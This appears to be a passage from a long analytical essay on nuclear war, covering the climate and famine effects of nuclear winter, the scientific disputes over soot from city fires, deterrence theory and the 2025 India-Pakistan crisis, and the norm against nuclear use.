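Arsenals are now far smaller than in 1983, so the old scenarios are out of date. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, sets out four wars for researchers to model. The total yields below are sums of the committee's rounded figures.

| War | Warheads | In or beside urban areas | Total yield, megatons |
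|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | about 815 |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | about 154 |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 3 |
| A single warhead, to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

The committee thinks a country would probably use about half its weapons, though some earlier studies assumed it would use all of them. Some would be in maintenance or held in reserve. The enemy would destroy others on the ground or in flight, and some would fail. Leaders might also escalate in steps and stop partway. The Academies' research council used the same fraction in a 1985 report and thought it correct to within a factor of two. The new review allows for more than double or less than half the number of warheads in its table.

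It also assumes that most warheads would go to missile silos, bases and other military targets outside cities. The choice of targets greatly affects the death toll. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) describes a famine model that Xia and Robock published with others in 2022. In the largest war modeled, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons hit urban targets in seven countries and kill 360 million people directly. That is more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states had deployed at the start of 2026.

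The Academies give no death tolls, but the famine model allows a rough estimate. In the model's largest war, each warhead directly kills about 82,000 people on average. At that rate, the 400 warheads used on cities in the Academies' American-Russian war would kill about 33 million people. In the same model, 250 warheads of the same yield kill 127 million people in India and Pakistan, or about 500,000 each, because the cities there are more crowded. At that rate, 400 warheads would kill about 200 million. The Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million people in six years.

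Congress did not ask the committee to study fallout. This is a large omission because 1,080 of the 2,000 warheads in the American-Russian war explode on or near the ground, where they would produce the most fallout. The war's 815 megatons are nearly twice the yield of all atmospheric tests. Scaling up von Hippel's estimate of cancer deaths from the tests gives very roughly 1.5 to 5.5 million deaths worldwide over thousands of years. An older American government study, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, estimated that a 6,500-megaton attack would cause 1 to 5.5 million cancer deaths inside the United States. Neither figure includes people who would die of radiation sickness within weeks. Blast and fire would still kill far more people than cancer would.

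### Fire and soot

The main scientific dispute is about the fires. Two teams have studied the same imaginary war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues concluded that about five million tons of soot would cause the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues found a much smaller effect that faded within five years, and no nuclear winter. Reisner's team works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

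Hess (2020) points out in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* that both teams used the same climate model. When Reisner's team put five million tons of soot into the upper air, they got much the same cooling as earlier studies. The teams therefore disagree about how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise.

Mills and colleagues took their soot estimate from an earlier calculation rather than simulating the fires. That calculation assumed each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. It multiplied the number of people in that area by the combustible material per person, the share that would burn and the soot from each kilogram burned, then subtracted 20 per cent for soot removed by rain. The fuel data came mostly from rich countries, so the earlier researchers halved the amount per person for South Asia. Mills's team placed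 the soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, based on simulations of smoke from the 1943 bombing of Hamburg and a 2001 Canadian forest fire. In the team's simulation, sunlight then heated the soot, and 60 to 70 per cent of it rose into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

Reisner and colleagues simulated the fireball and the fire in a suburb of Atlanta, for which they had detailed data. The fires produced 3.7 million tons of soot in total, not much less than in the other study. But most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 per cent within two months.

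In 2019 Robock and two colleagues objected that the suburb held too little fuel. By a rule of thumb from the Second World War, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of combustible material per square metre. Robock's group calculated that the suburb had 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the area that a Hiroshima-sized fire would cover, and 9.1 across the whole simulated area. They also criticised the simulation for covering only 40 minutes, when the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours. The simulation also used dry air, so no storm clouds could form above the fire. Such clouds release heat that can lift smoke into the stratosphere, as happened over British Columbia in 2017.

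Reisner's team answered with new simulations. With 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the fire made about twice as much soot as before. With 720 kilograms it made only six times as much, because the flames ran short of oxygen. The team also said their original figure of 3.7 million tons was probably 10 to 100 times too high, since they had assumed that all the burning carbon became soot. Six times that figure is about 22 million tons, and dividing by 10 to 100 leaves 0.2 to 2.2 million, less than half of what Mills's team used. Reisner's team also expects concrete buildings to collapse into rubble that smoulders instead of blazing. Rain from storm clouds might remove as much soot as the clouds' heat lifts.

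A third team, Wagman and colleagues (2020), simulated the same war with both kinds of city in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelling the smoke plumes from individual fires. With 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, all of it burning, the world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C, according to ZME Science. With 10 kilograms, the soot stayed in the lower and middle atmosphere and had no global effect. The amount of fuel alone can therefore determine whether a regional war changes the climate.

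Nobody has a good estimate of how much fuel cities hold. The estimates behind Mills's study range from 126 to 945 kilograms per square metre for the 50 main urban targets in India and Pakistan. Hamburg, which certainly burned in a firestorm, had an estimated 120 to 470. The South Asian figures look high for cities built mostly of concrete, even very crowded ones, while the Atlanta suburb looks too sparse to represent central Karachi or Mumbai. The National Academies say that researchers know much less about fuel in cities than in the countryside. They add that blast can put out fires or start new ones by breaking buildings open, and that older urban fires may be poor guides to modern cities.

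The Los Alamos result does not rule out nuclear winter after a larger war. In a 2019 seminar that Hess describes, Reisner estimated that an attack would have to hit at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to affect the climate significantly. In the Academies' scenario for an American-Russian war, 400 warheads explode in or near urban areas. However, Reisner's simulations had not produced a firestorm in Los Angeles or Chicago with a 100-kiloton weapon.

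### Lost sunlight and cooling

Scientists are more confident about what soot does once it reaches the stratosphere, because they have observed it after large forest fires. Smoke from Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 warmed in the sun, rose into the stratosphere and circled the world for months. But those fires put only 6,000 to 20,000 tons of soot into the stratosphere, and five million tons is at least 250 times as much.

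In the simulations behind the famine model, five million tons of soot cools the world's farmland by up to 1.5 °C, and 150 million tons, the amount from the model's largest war, cools it by up to 14.8 °C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C colder on average in the last ice age, though land cools more than the sea. The worst cold comes within two years after the war, and some cooling lasts more than ten. In Mills's study, the soot in the stratosphere takes 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting amount. The soot also heats the stratosphere enough to destroy 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas, which lets through more ultraviolet light. Killing frosts shorten the growing season by up to 40 days.

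Newer work has reached similar results with a different climate model. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar and colleagues, 2026) used the UK Earth System Model to simulate a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, while Russia cooled by 5 °C and the United States by 4 °C. Rain and snow decreased by about 40 per cent across mid-latitude farmland, and the climate took about six years to recover. About 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material that travelled with the soot came down in the southern hemisphere.

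That study starts with five million tons of soot in the stratosphere, so it does not settle the dispute over fires. Ranjithkumar and colleagues estimate in a supplement that the whole border region holds 210 to 450 million tons of combustible material. The soot would weigh 1 to 2 per cent as much. A hundred fires as large as Hiroshima's would cover only about 0.2 per cent of the region, so they would have to start where the fuel is extremely concentrated to produce that much soot.

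The National Academies call the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" compared with knowledge of fires, ecosystems and societies. Researchers are still unsure about some of the physics, including how big the soot particles would be, how much organic material would coat them and how quickly rain would remove them. Studies of how the oceans would respond have also depended on a single model.

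### Harvests and famine

The 2022 famine model links a climate model to models of crops and fisheries. It uses changes in temperature, rain and sunlight to predict harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat in each part of the world, and applies the average loss to other crops. It then calculates how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war, when stored food has run out. In this scenario, countries stop trading food, and people eat half the grain now fed to animals. Each country feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else gets nothing.

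| Soot, million tons | Warheads on cities | Yield of each, kilotons | Direct deaths, millions | People without food, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with attacks on China as well. The model uses 2010 populations, which total 6.7 billion people in the countries it covers. Robock and colleagues now estimate about 6 billion famine deaths for the largest war, even if people waste no food. That is probably the same result scaled up to today's population.

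Five million tons of soot would cut the calories from the main crops by an average of 7 per cent over five years. In another group of crop models, the loss is about 12 per cent in the first year, larger than any natural loss on record. With 47 million tons, crop production would fall by up to half, and with 150 million tons by about 90 per cent. Wild sea fish would help little, because they supply only a small share of the world's calories. Losses would be worst in the north. In the largest war, the food available in China, Russia and the United States would drop by about 99 per cent. Australia would do much better, partly because the wheat it relies on would suffer little in the cooler weather.

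In the smaller wars, how many people starve depends largely on trade. In the model, if countries stopped trading food in an ordinary year without a war, about 5 per cent of people, or roughly 350 million, would go unfed. That is more than the 255 million in the table's smallest war, though that figure assumes people eat some of the grain now fed to animals. If everyone shared food equally, stopped wasting it at home and ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for the whole world even with 47 million tons of soot. Countries would probably not share food equally, since exporters often keep it at home when harvests fail. But up to that amount of soot, the deaths would come from how people distributed the food as well as from the cold. With 150 million tons, sharing could not save most people, because the world's food supply would fall by more than 70 per cent.

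The model leaves out things that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damaged roads and ports, fallout, and ultraviolet light. It also leaves out ways people could adapt, such as planting hardier crops, farming warmer land, eating seaweed, or growing food that needs little light, and it ignores that deaths in the war would leave fewer people to feed. Robock and colleagues think the omissions make their estimates too low on balance. That seems likely for the countries that warheads hit, but is less clear for the rest of the world, where several years of hunger would give people strong reasons to adapt.

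The American-Russian war that the Academies describe would put about 88 megatons on urban areas, a fifth of the 440 megatons in the model's largest war. If soot rose in proportion, the war would produce about 30 million tons of it and leave an estimated 1.4 to 2.1 billion people without food, based on the table. That toll could be higher if the warheads hit the most densely built cities first. It could be far lower if the Los Alamos team is right about fires, though the loss of American, Russian and European grain exports would still cause hunger in countries that import their food.

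### The review and its critics

The Academies declined to predict outcomes for their four war scenarios. They did no modelling, and they concluded that so much uncertainty builds up along the chain of effects that nobody can precisely predict the result of a particular war. They called for several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. Salem (2025) reported in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* that speakers at the launch advised researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes".

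Robock and colleagues read the review as support for their position. They think scientists no longer need to ask whether a nuclear war could severely damage the environment, only how to model the damage better. This is fair for the effects of soot in the stratosphere, but they say little about how much soot would get there. They also complain that no important American federal agency pays for such research, and they want Congress to make the Defense Department include climate and famine in its war planning.

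Ross, a historian, thinks the scientists' employers help to explain the dispute. University researchers and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories have questioned it. Ross points out that the laboratories benefit from spending on weapons and says they do not work with their civilian colleagues. That is a reason to examine their assumptions carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. The split is also incomplete, because Wagman's team, which found cooling from dense cities, was based at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory.

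The United Nations has begun a study that may reconcile the two camps. The General Assembly voted for it in December 2024, and China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour. According to the UN disarmament office's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, 21 experts will study effects ranging from radiation to agriculture, including the fallout that the Academies left out, and report to the General Assembly in 2027. Before the panel had done its research, its deputy chair, an atomic bomb survivor named Tomonaga, told reporters that it hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 but has not yet published its findings.

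### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Of the three things people could mean by a nuclear war "ending the world", mass death has by far the strongest case. A few hundred warheads on large cities would be enough to cause it, even without any effect of soot on the climate, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one small bomb can do. The main argument against it is that leaders might use very few weapons or avoid cities. That is possible, but hard to rely on in a war between countries with thousands of warheads.

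Collapse would mean that governments, industry and trade broke down across most of the world and did not recover for generations. A large war seems likely to cause such a breakdown in the countries attacked. Within hours they could lose their capitals, ports, power stations and refineries, along with many of the people who knew how to run them. Other countries buy medicines, fertiliser, fuel and machine parts from them. The National Academies warn that failures could spread through supply chains, finance and communications, but note that these connections could also bring help.

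Collapse might not be worldwide, because every warhead in the Academies' scenario of an American-Russian war explodes between 20 and 70 degrees north. South America, southern Africa and Australia would keep their cities and most of their skilled workers. Germany and Japan rebuilt within about two decades of 1945, but they had help from a rich United States, and that help would not be available this time. Collapse almost everywhere would be plausible with 150 million tons of soot, but with five million or less, many countries would probably recover after some very hard years.

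A war that wrecked several of the world's largest economies would change how most people live, even without collapse or nuclear winter. Nuclear weapons could therefore reshape civilisation, whoever is right about how the fires would affect the climate.

A large nuclear war seems unlikely to cause human extinction. The worst case in the famine model still leaves food for about 1.4 billion people, using crops and methods farmers already have. If 99 per cent of humanity died, about 80 million people would remain, many times the number alive when farming began. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill everyone, on every continent and remote island, before the cold eased after about a decade. Some officials and scientists have nevertheless taken the possibility seriously. Robert Cutler, an adviser to President Eisenhower, wrote in a 1958 memo about a war exercise: "It is possible that life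 on the planet might be extinguished." Some scientists also raised human extinction as a possibility in the 1980s, when the arsenals were several times larger.

No climate or food model predicts anything close to that result. But the models leave out some dangers, including the combined effects of hunger, ultraviolet light, disease and further wars among the survivors, so the risk is not zero. Other species would suffer too. In the largest war modelled, the growth of the ocean's microscopic plants falls by up to 37 per cent, and the Academies expect harm to coral reefs and perhaps local extinctions on land. Most species are less widespread and less adaptable than people, so some would probably go extinct.

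## The first explanation: fear of retaliation

The theory that fear of retaliation has prevented nuclear war is more convincing for large, deliberate attacks on a nuclear-armed country than for small wars, promises to defend allies, or accidents.

### Why retaliation might keep the peace

Many of the scientists who built the bomb expected it to favour aggressors, because a surprise attack could destroy a country's cities before the country could mobilise. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. If the victim could hit back, the attacker would gain little by destroying its cities a few hours before losing its own. Brodie thought that believing there was a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attacker. He wrote that the main purpose of the American military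 had been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz developed the argument further. Governments often start wars because they expect to win or think they could live with defeat. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although each believed the two sides were evenly matched. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States hoping that the Americans would tire of fighting. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons ended such hopes, because leaders do not need a careful estimate of the enemy's strength to see that they might lose several cities. In a later essay, *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz called them "the only weapons ever invented that work decisively against their own use".

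Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of war, makes a more cautious case in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2015). He argues that no leader can be sure how a war between nuclear powers would develop, so sensible leaders avoid any situation that might create pressure to use the weapons. Freedman points out that democratic and totalitarian governments, both confident and anxious, have all shown this restraint for decades. But he does not expect it to last forever, because a long and brutal war can make people do things that would have appalled them at the start.

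### The arithmetic

Suppose an attacker would gain G from an attack, would lose L if the victim retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. Its expected loss is p × L, so the attack is worth making only if G is greater than p × L.

Suppose that the gain G is 10 and the loss L is 1,000. The attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. In a conventional war, where the loss from retaliation might be only 20, the attack would be worthwhile at any chance below 50 per cent. This is why Brodie and Waltz thought that nuclear threats could work even when people doubted they would be carried out. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real war, but Waltz thought that leaders would be deterred without calculating them, as long as they disliked running catastrophic risks.

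The formula assumes that a government loses nothing by holding back. If its leaders expect to lose 500 if they hold back, perhaps because they are about to lose a war, an attack that would prevent that loss is worth 510. The attack is then worth making unless the chance of retaliation is above 51 per cent. Deterrence is therefore much weaker against desperate leaders. Waltz answered that other countries understand this and will take care not to make a nuclear power desperate.

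### Surviving the first blow

A country can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, does not require most of the arsenal to survive. A first strike that destroys 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads leaves 50. At the average death tolls per warhead in the 2022 famine model, 50 warheads on cities would kill between about 4 million and 25 million people, with the highest toll in crowded South Asian cities. Even if 40 of the 50 failed, the other ten would kill at least 800,000.

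Small arsenals can also be hard to destroy completely. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 warheads, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. Waltz gives the example of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee 100 per cent. An attacker also has to know how many weapons there are, where they are, and that nobody will move or fire them first. Satellites and accurate missiles have probably made such an attack easier since 1981, which is a bigger problem for a country with a few dozen warheads than for Russia or the United States.

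If each side could disarm the other by striking first, each would have a reason to attack quickly in a crisis. Submarines make a disarming strike much less likely to succeed. Missile silos stay in one place and bombers need airfields, but a submarine can hide at sea for months. Waltz noted that a Soviet attack on America's land-based missiles would still leave thousands of American warheads at sea. A government that knows its submarines will survive can also wait to find out whether a warning of attack is false. Submarines are easy targets in port, so Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times.

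By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike and destroy the attacker, a condition strategists called mutual assured destruction. According to Freedman, it arose because survivable weapons were easier to build than weapons that could reliably destroy them, not because either side chose it as a policy.

### Threats too costly to carry out

Threatening retaliation may not deter an attack. If a first strike destroyed most of a country's missiles but spared its cities, retaliating would not undo the damage, and the enemy would probably destroy the cities in reply. A rational leader might therefore do nothing, and an attacker who expected that might launch the first strike.

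Waltz thought this worry overlooked the attacker's decision. The attacker would be risking its own cities on the assumption that the victim's leaders would stay calm and act sensibly during a nuclear attack. Given the numbers above, even a 2 per cent chance that they would not is too high.

The economist Thomas Schelling offered another solution, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can raise the risk of nuclear war without threatening to start one on purpose, for example by moving troops to a disputed border or putting its forces on alert. War might then begin through a mistake or because commanders lose control. If this creates a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would bring a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 20, twice the gain of 10 in the earlier example. Such a threat is easier to believe because the government only has to accept a small risk of disaster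 rather than choose disaster.

The government that makes the threat runs the same risk as its opponent. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, explains that the result of such a crisis depends on which side is willing to risk more, whatever the size of the two arsenals. Waltz expected this to favour defenders, since people usually care more about keeping their own territory than taking someone else's. But the risk accumulates over repeated crises. If each crisis had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, the total chance over ten crises would be about 18 per cent.

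### India and Pakistan

If both sides feel safe from nuclear war, they may also feel safer fighting smaller wars. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. A border raid might gain 2, while a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000. If the raid has a one in a thousand chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 1, so the raid is worth making, although an invasion would not be.

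India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India spent about two months driving them out, and several hundred soldiers died on each side. Pakistan withdrew its remaining forces in July under American pressure. Having nuclear weapons may have encouraged Pakistan to try this, since its leaders could expect India to avoid a big war. The weapons may also partly explain why India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line, although that restraint also won India diplomatic support.

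In the later essay, Waltz claimed that states with nuclear weapons "have never fought one another". Kargil and the deadly border clashes between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 show that this is too strong, but no two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war. Waltz's 1981 argument fits Kashmir better, because he said then that deterrence does not reliably cover disputed land.

In the spring of 2025 the two countries fought again. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it described as terrorist camps at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft that day. Over the next three days, the two sides attacked each other with drones and missiles, and India hit a series of Pakistani air bases.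 Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) estimates that fewer than 200 people died. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil.

Both governments set limits on the fighting. India's first strikes avoided Pakistani military targets. Clary found no evidence that either side sent piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and ground troops exchanged fire only in Kashmir. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, notes that India also avoided army movements that threatened an invasion, which would have crossed one of Pakistan's red lines for nuclear use. A former Indian officer told McClafferty that "if you go nuclear it is going to affect both sides equally badly".

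The riskiest moment was probably early on 10 May, when India struck the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. The body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations has its offices just over a mile away, according to the newspaper BusinessWorld. Pakistani leaders could have taken the strike as the start of an attempt to destroy their ability to retaliate. A few hours later, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. By mid-morning the defence minister was denying that it would meet. American officials had become alarmed the day before, apparently because of intelligence that they have not made public, and they called both sides repeatedly. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

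It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from fear of nuclear war. Clary thinks nuclear weapons strongly influenced both sides, although the two governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. But the fighting was also expensive, the Americans were pressing for a ceasefire, and each government could already tell its public that it had won.

The two countries also drew opposite lessons. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike again after any future terrorist attack. Indian analysts think the crisis proved that there is room for conventional war without nuclear escalation, while Pakistani officials think their counterattacks proved that there is none. Pakistan's policy is to threaten nuclear use if it faces a large conventional attack, which is meant to raise p for smaller wars too. India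 has nevertheless gone further each time. It sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016, used aircraft against Pakistan in 2019, and fired cruise missiles deep into the country in 2025. Each time, both sides learned that they could go further without a nuclear war, but not where the limit is.

### Accidents, irrational leaders and doubtful promises

Fear of retaliation can influence deliberate decisions, but it does not directly prevent accidents. The arms control expert Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019), gives deterrence some of the credit for the absence of nuclear war, but says it cannot explain why serious accidents with the weapons never caused a nuclear explosion. Waltz thought that governments had every reason to look after their weapons, and that those with secure forces could wait out a false alarm. That should make disasters less common,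 but it cannot prevent every mistake. In 2022, for example, India accidentally launched a cruise missile in peacetime. In an earlier post, Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), Krepon called Waltz's debate with Scott Sagan, who expected accidents and miscalculations, an unfair fight because Sagan needed to be right only once.

People also worry about leaders who might not care what retaliation would do to their country. Waltz replied that even notorious rulers become careful when their own power is at risk. Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, stopped provoking Britain as soon as it looked as if British troops might come. Waltz believed nuclear weapons would have deterred Hitler in 1939, when he still calculated his risks, but admitted Hitler might well have used them in 1945, when he had nothing left to lose. Waltz answered that no one would push a nuclear power that far, and that generals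 might refuse to obey. When Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare in early 1945, nobody carried out the order.

This is less reassuring than the rest of Waltz's case. It depends on enemies knowing when to stop, and on officers disobeying in the few minutes they might have. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Brodie was more modest. He hoped only that the generals of a "madman" ruler would see that aggression would bring heavy losses on their own side.

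A country's promise to defend an ally is harder to believe than its threat to defend itself. In *Deterrence, Norms, and the Uncomfortable Realities of a New Nuclear Age*, Brown (2020) doubts that the United States would risk its own cities for a small country on Russia's border. He also suggests that China might use low-yield nuclear weapons against military bases in Taiwan, expecting the United States to stay out. Britain and France had similar doubts during the Cold War, which is partly why they have their own nuclear weapons.

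Waltz's reply was again that the attacker only has to think the Americans might retaliate. American troops in Europe make retaliation more likely, because an attack there would kill Americans. Freedman sees Russia's choice of targets as evidence that the American promise deters attacks. Russia has attacked Georgia and Ukraine, which are outside NATO, but has only threatened Estonia, which is a member. NATO's conventional forces may also have deterred Russia. Deterrence has a smaller margin when an attacker badly wants the prize. If G is 100 instead of 10, the chance of retaliation has to be above 10 per cent to deter an attack, and an American promise to defend another country may not always seem that reliable.

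Fear of nuclear retaliation explains least about the years before 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. Brodie wrote in 1946 that other countries could take some comfort from America's "conspicuous weariness of war".

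## The second explanation: a norm against use

Since 1945, several nuclear powers have fought enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but none has used the bomb on them. People who attribute this to a norm think leaders held back because they, or people whose support they needed, had come to see nuclear use as wrong. There is good evidence for this in the United States but little for most other countries.

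### Wars without a nuclear threat

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes the best-known case for the norm in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), which starts from events that deterrence explains badly. The United States did not use the bomb again while it had a monopoly, or in the years afterward when it was still far ahead. It later fought in Vietnam and Iraq without using nuclear weapons. Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan.

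Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that had them. China sent its army against American troops in Korea in 1950, 14 years before its first nuclear test, and Argentina invaded the Falklands, a British territory. Tannenwald suggests that such governments felt safer because they knew how most of the world regarded nuclear weapons. Argentina's leaders might have felt equally safe if they had judged that Britain would not think the islands worth a nuclear attack, though even that assumes such an attack would have had some special drawback for Britain.

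Tannenwald gives some credit to deterrence, military practicalities and luck as well as to the norm. John Mueller, another political scientist, thinks that industrial countries were becoming less willing to fight major wars anyway and that nuclear weapons made no difference. In a 2007 book also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald replies that there were still plenty of smaller wars, and that deterrence explains least in those.

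### How a taboo would restrain a leader

Tannenwald uses "norm" to mean a shared standard of right and wrong behaviour. A taboo is an especially strong norm against something dangerous, which people do not do and may not even discuss. The nuclear taboo applies to using the weapons first. It is a belief, separate from the record of non-use it is supposed to help explain.

The belief might restrain a leader through conscience. Dean Rusk, a senior American diplomat during the Korean War and later secretary of state, said that after destroying Chinese cities "we would have worn the mark of Cain for generations to come." A leader without such scruples may still fear how voters and allies would react. Or officials may rule out nuclear weapons before anyone weighs their advantages. During the 1991 war with Iraq, the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said "we just don't do things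 like that."

Fear of how others would react can be added to the deterrence calculation. Without that fear, any gain G would justify a nuclear attack on an enemy that cannot retaliate, because p is zero. If using a nuclear weapon always does the attacker harm C, through lost allies and public anger, the attack is worth making only if G is greater than p × L + C. With a gain of 10 and no risk of retaliation, a C of 11 would prevent the attack. The same C would not stop a government that expected to lose 500 by holding back. Conscience might, because a leader who thinks the attack is simply wrong does not weigh gains against losses.

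The norm may also have shaped reasons for non-use that look purely practical. President Truman was reluctant to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons, and Tannenwald thinks this may have delayed American planning for their use on the battlefield. When the Korean War began, the troops had not been trained for such use. Some generals also said that Korea offered few good targets, but Tannenwald notes that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find plenty. It is hard to tell whether officers' views of the targets shaped their views of the bomb or the other way round.

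### Taboo or tradition

T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) tells much the same history but puts more weight on self-interest. Paul argues that a government that used a nuclear weapon would ruin its reputation and set a precedent others might follow. So leaders who care about how other countries see them hold back, whether or not they have moral objections. Scott Sagan, the critic of Waltz, also prefers to call non-use a tradition based on prudence.

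The two accounts differ most over what would happen if someone broke the rule. A tradition that depends on an unbroken record would be much weaker after the first breach, but people who hold a taboo might condemn the breach and become more determined to prevent another. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, thinks this is possible but far from certain. She considers the nuclear taboo more fragile than the incest taboo, because a nuclear explosion is very public and there are few ways to contain its effects on other states. Michael Krepon was more pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Seventy Years Without an A-Bombing* (2015). He thought one more explosion might do some good only in very unusual circumstances, such as a small blast at sea or on the user's own territory that nobody answered.

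Tannenwald prefers the word "taboo" mainly because leaders used it themselves and spoke of nuclear use as a moral matter. This is some evidence of a moral belief. But people also call things taboo when they see nothing wrong with them and only fear what others would think, which is closer to Paul's account.

### The line between none and some

Schelling explained why the rule covers even very small nuclear weapons. Enemies at war can rarely negotiate limits, so they need limits that both can recognise without talking. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, but allowing some would leave no obvious place to stop. "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Schelling asked, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*.

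Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields rather than cities, test this line because a single use might do little harm to civilians. Suppose an invasion fleet is heading for Taiwan and the defenders destroy part of it with a one-kiloton warhead, far from land. They kill only soldiers and sailors, perhaps no more than a large conventional attack would have killed. The attacker replies with a similar warhead against the defenders' ships. The next target is an air base, then a port with a town around it, and by then one side is using 10-kiloton warheads. Each step is only a little worse than the last, and without the clear limit of no nuclear use, neither side knows where the other intends to stop.

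In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) points out that by about 1960 the United States could build nuclear weapons less powerful than its largest conventional ones, so size no longer separated the two kinds. The neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings, caused an outcry in 1977 and 1978, partly because it seemed too easy to use. President Carter decided not to produce it. Schelling also saw experts dismiss, unanimously and without argument, a 1970s proposal to generate electricity by exploding tiny fusion bombs in underground caverns.

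The weapons physicist Samuel Cohen met the same reaction in 1965. According to Tannenwald, Cohen described to State Department planners some hypothetical weapons that would use a small nuclear explosion to hurl metal or conventional explosives at a target, so that the effects there would be entirely conventional. The planners all opposed the idea, even when the explosion would take place in the United States, because they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever it did to the target.

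Not all strategists accepted the line against nuclear use. Brodie argued in *Escalation and Nuclear Option* that using tactical nuclear weapons seemed at least as likely to stop a war from growing as to make it grow. The outcome depended on what the enemy wanted and feared, and a frightened enemy might stop. Nobody has tested this, but if Brodie was wrong about the enemy, the line would be very hard to restore during the war.

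### How the norm formed

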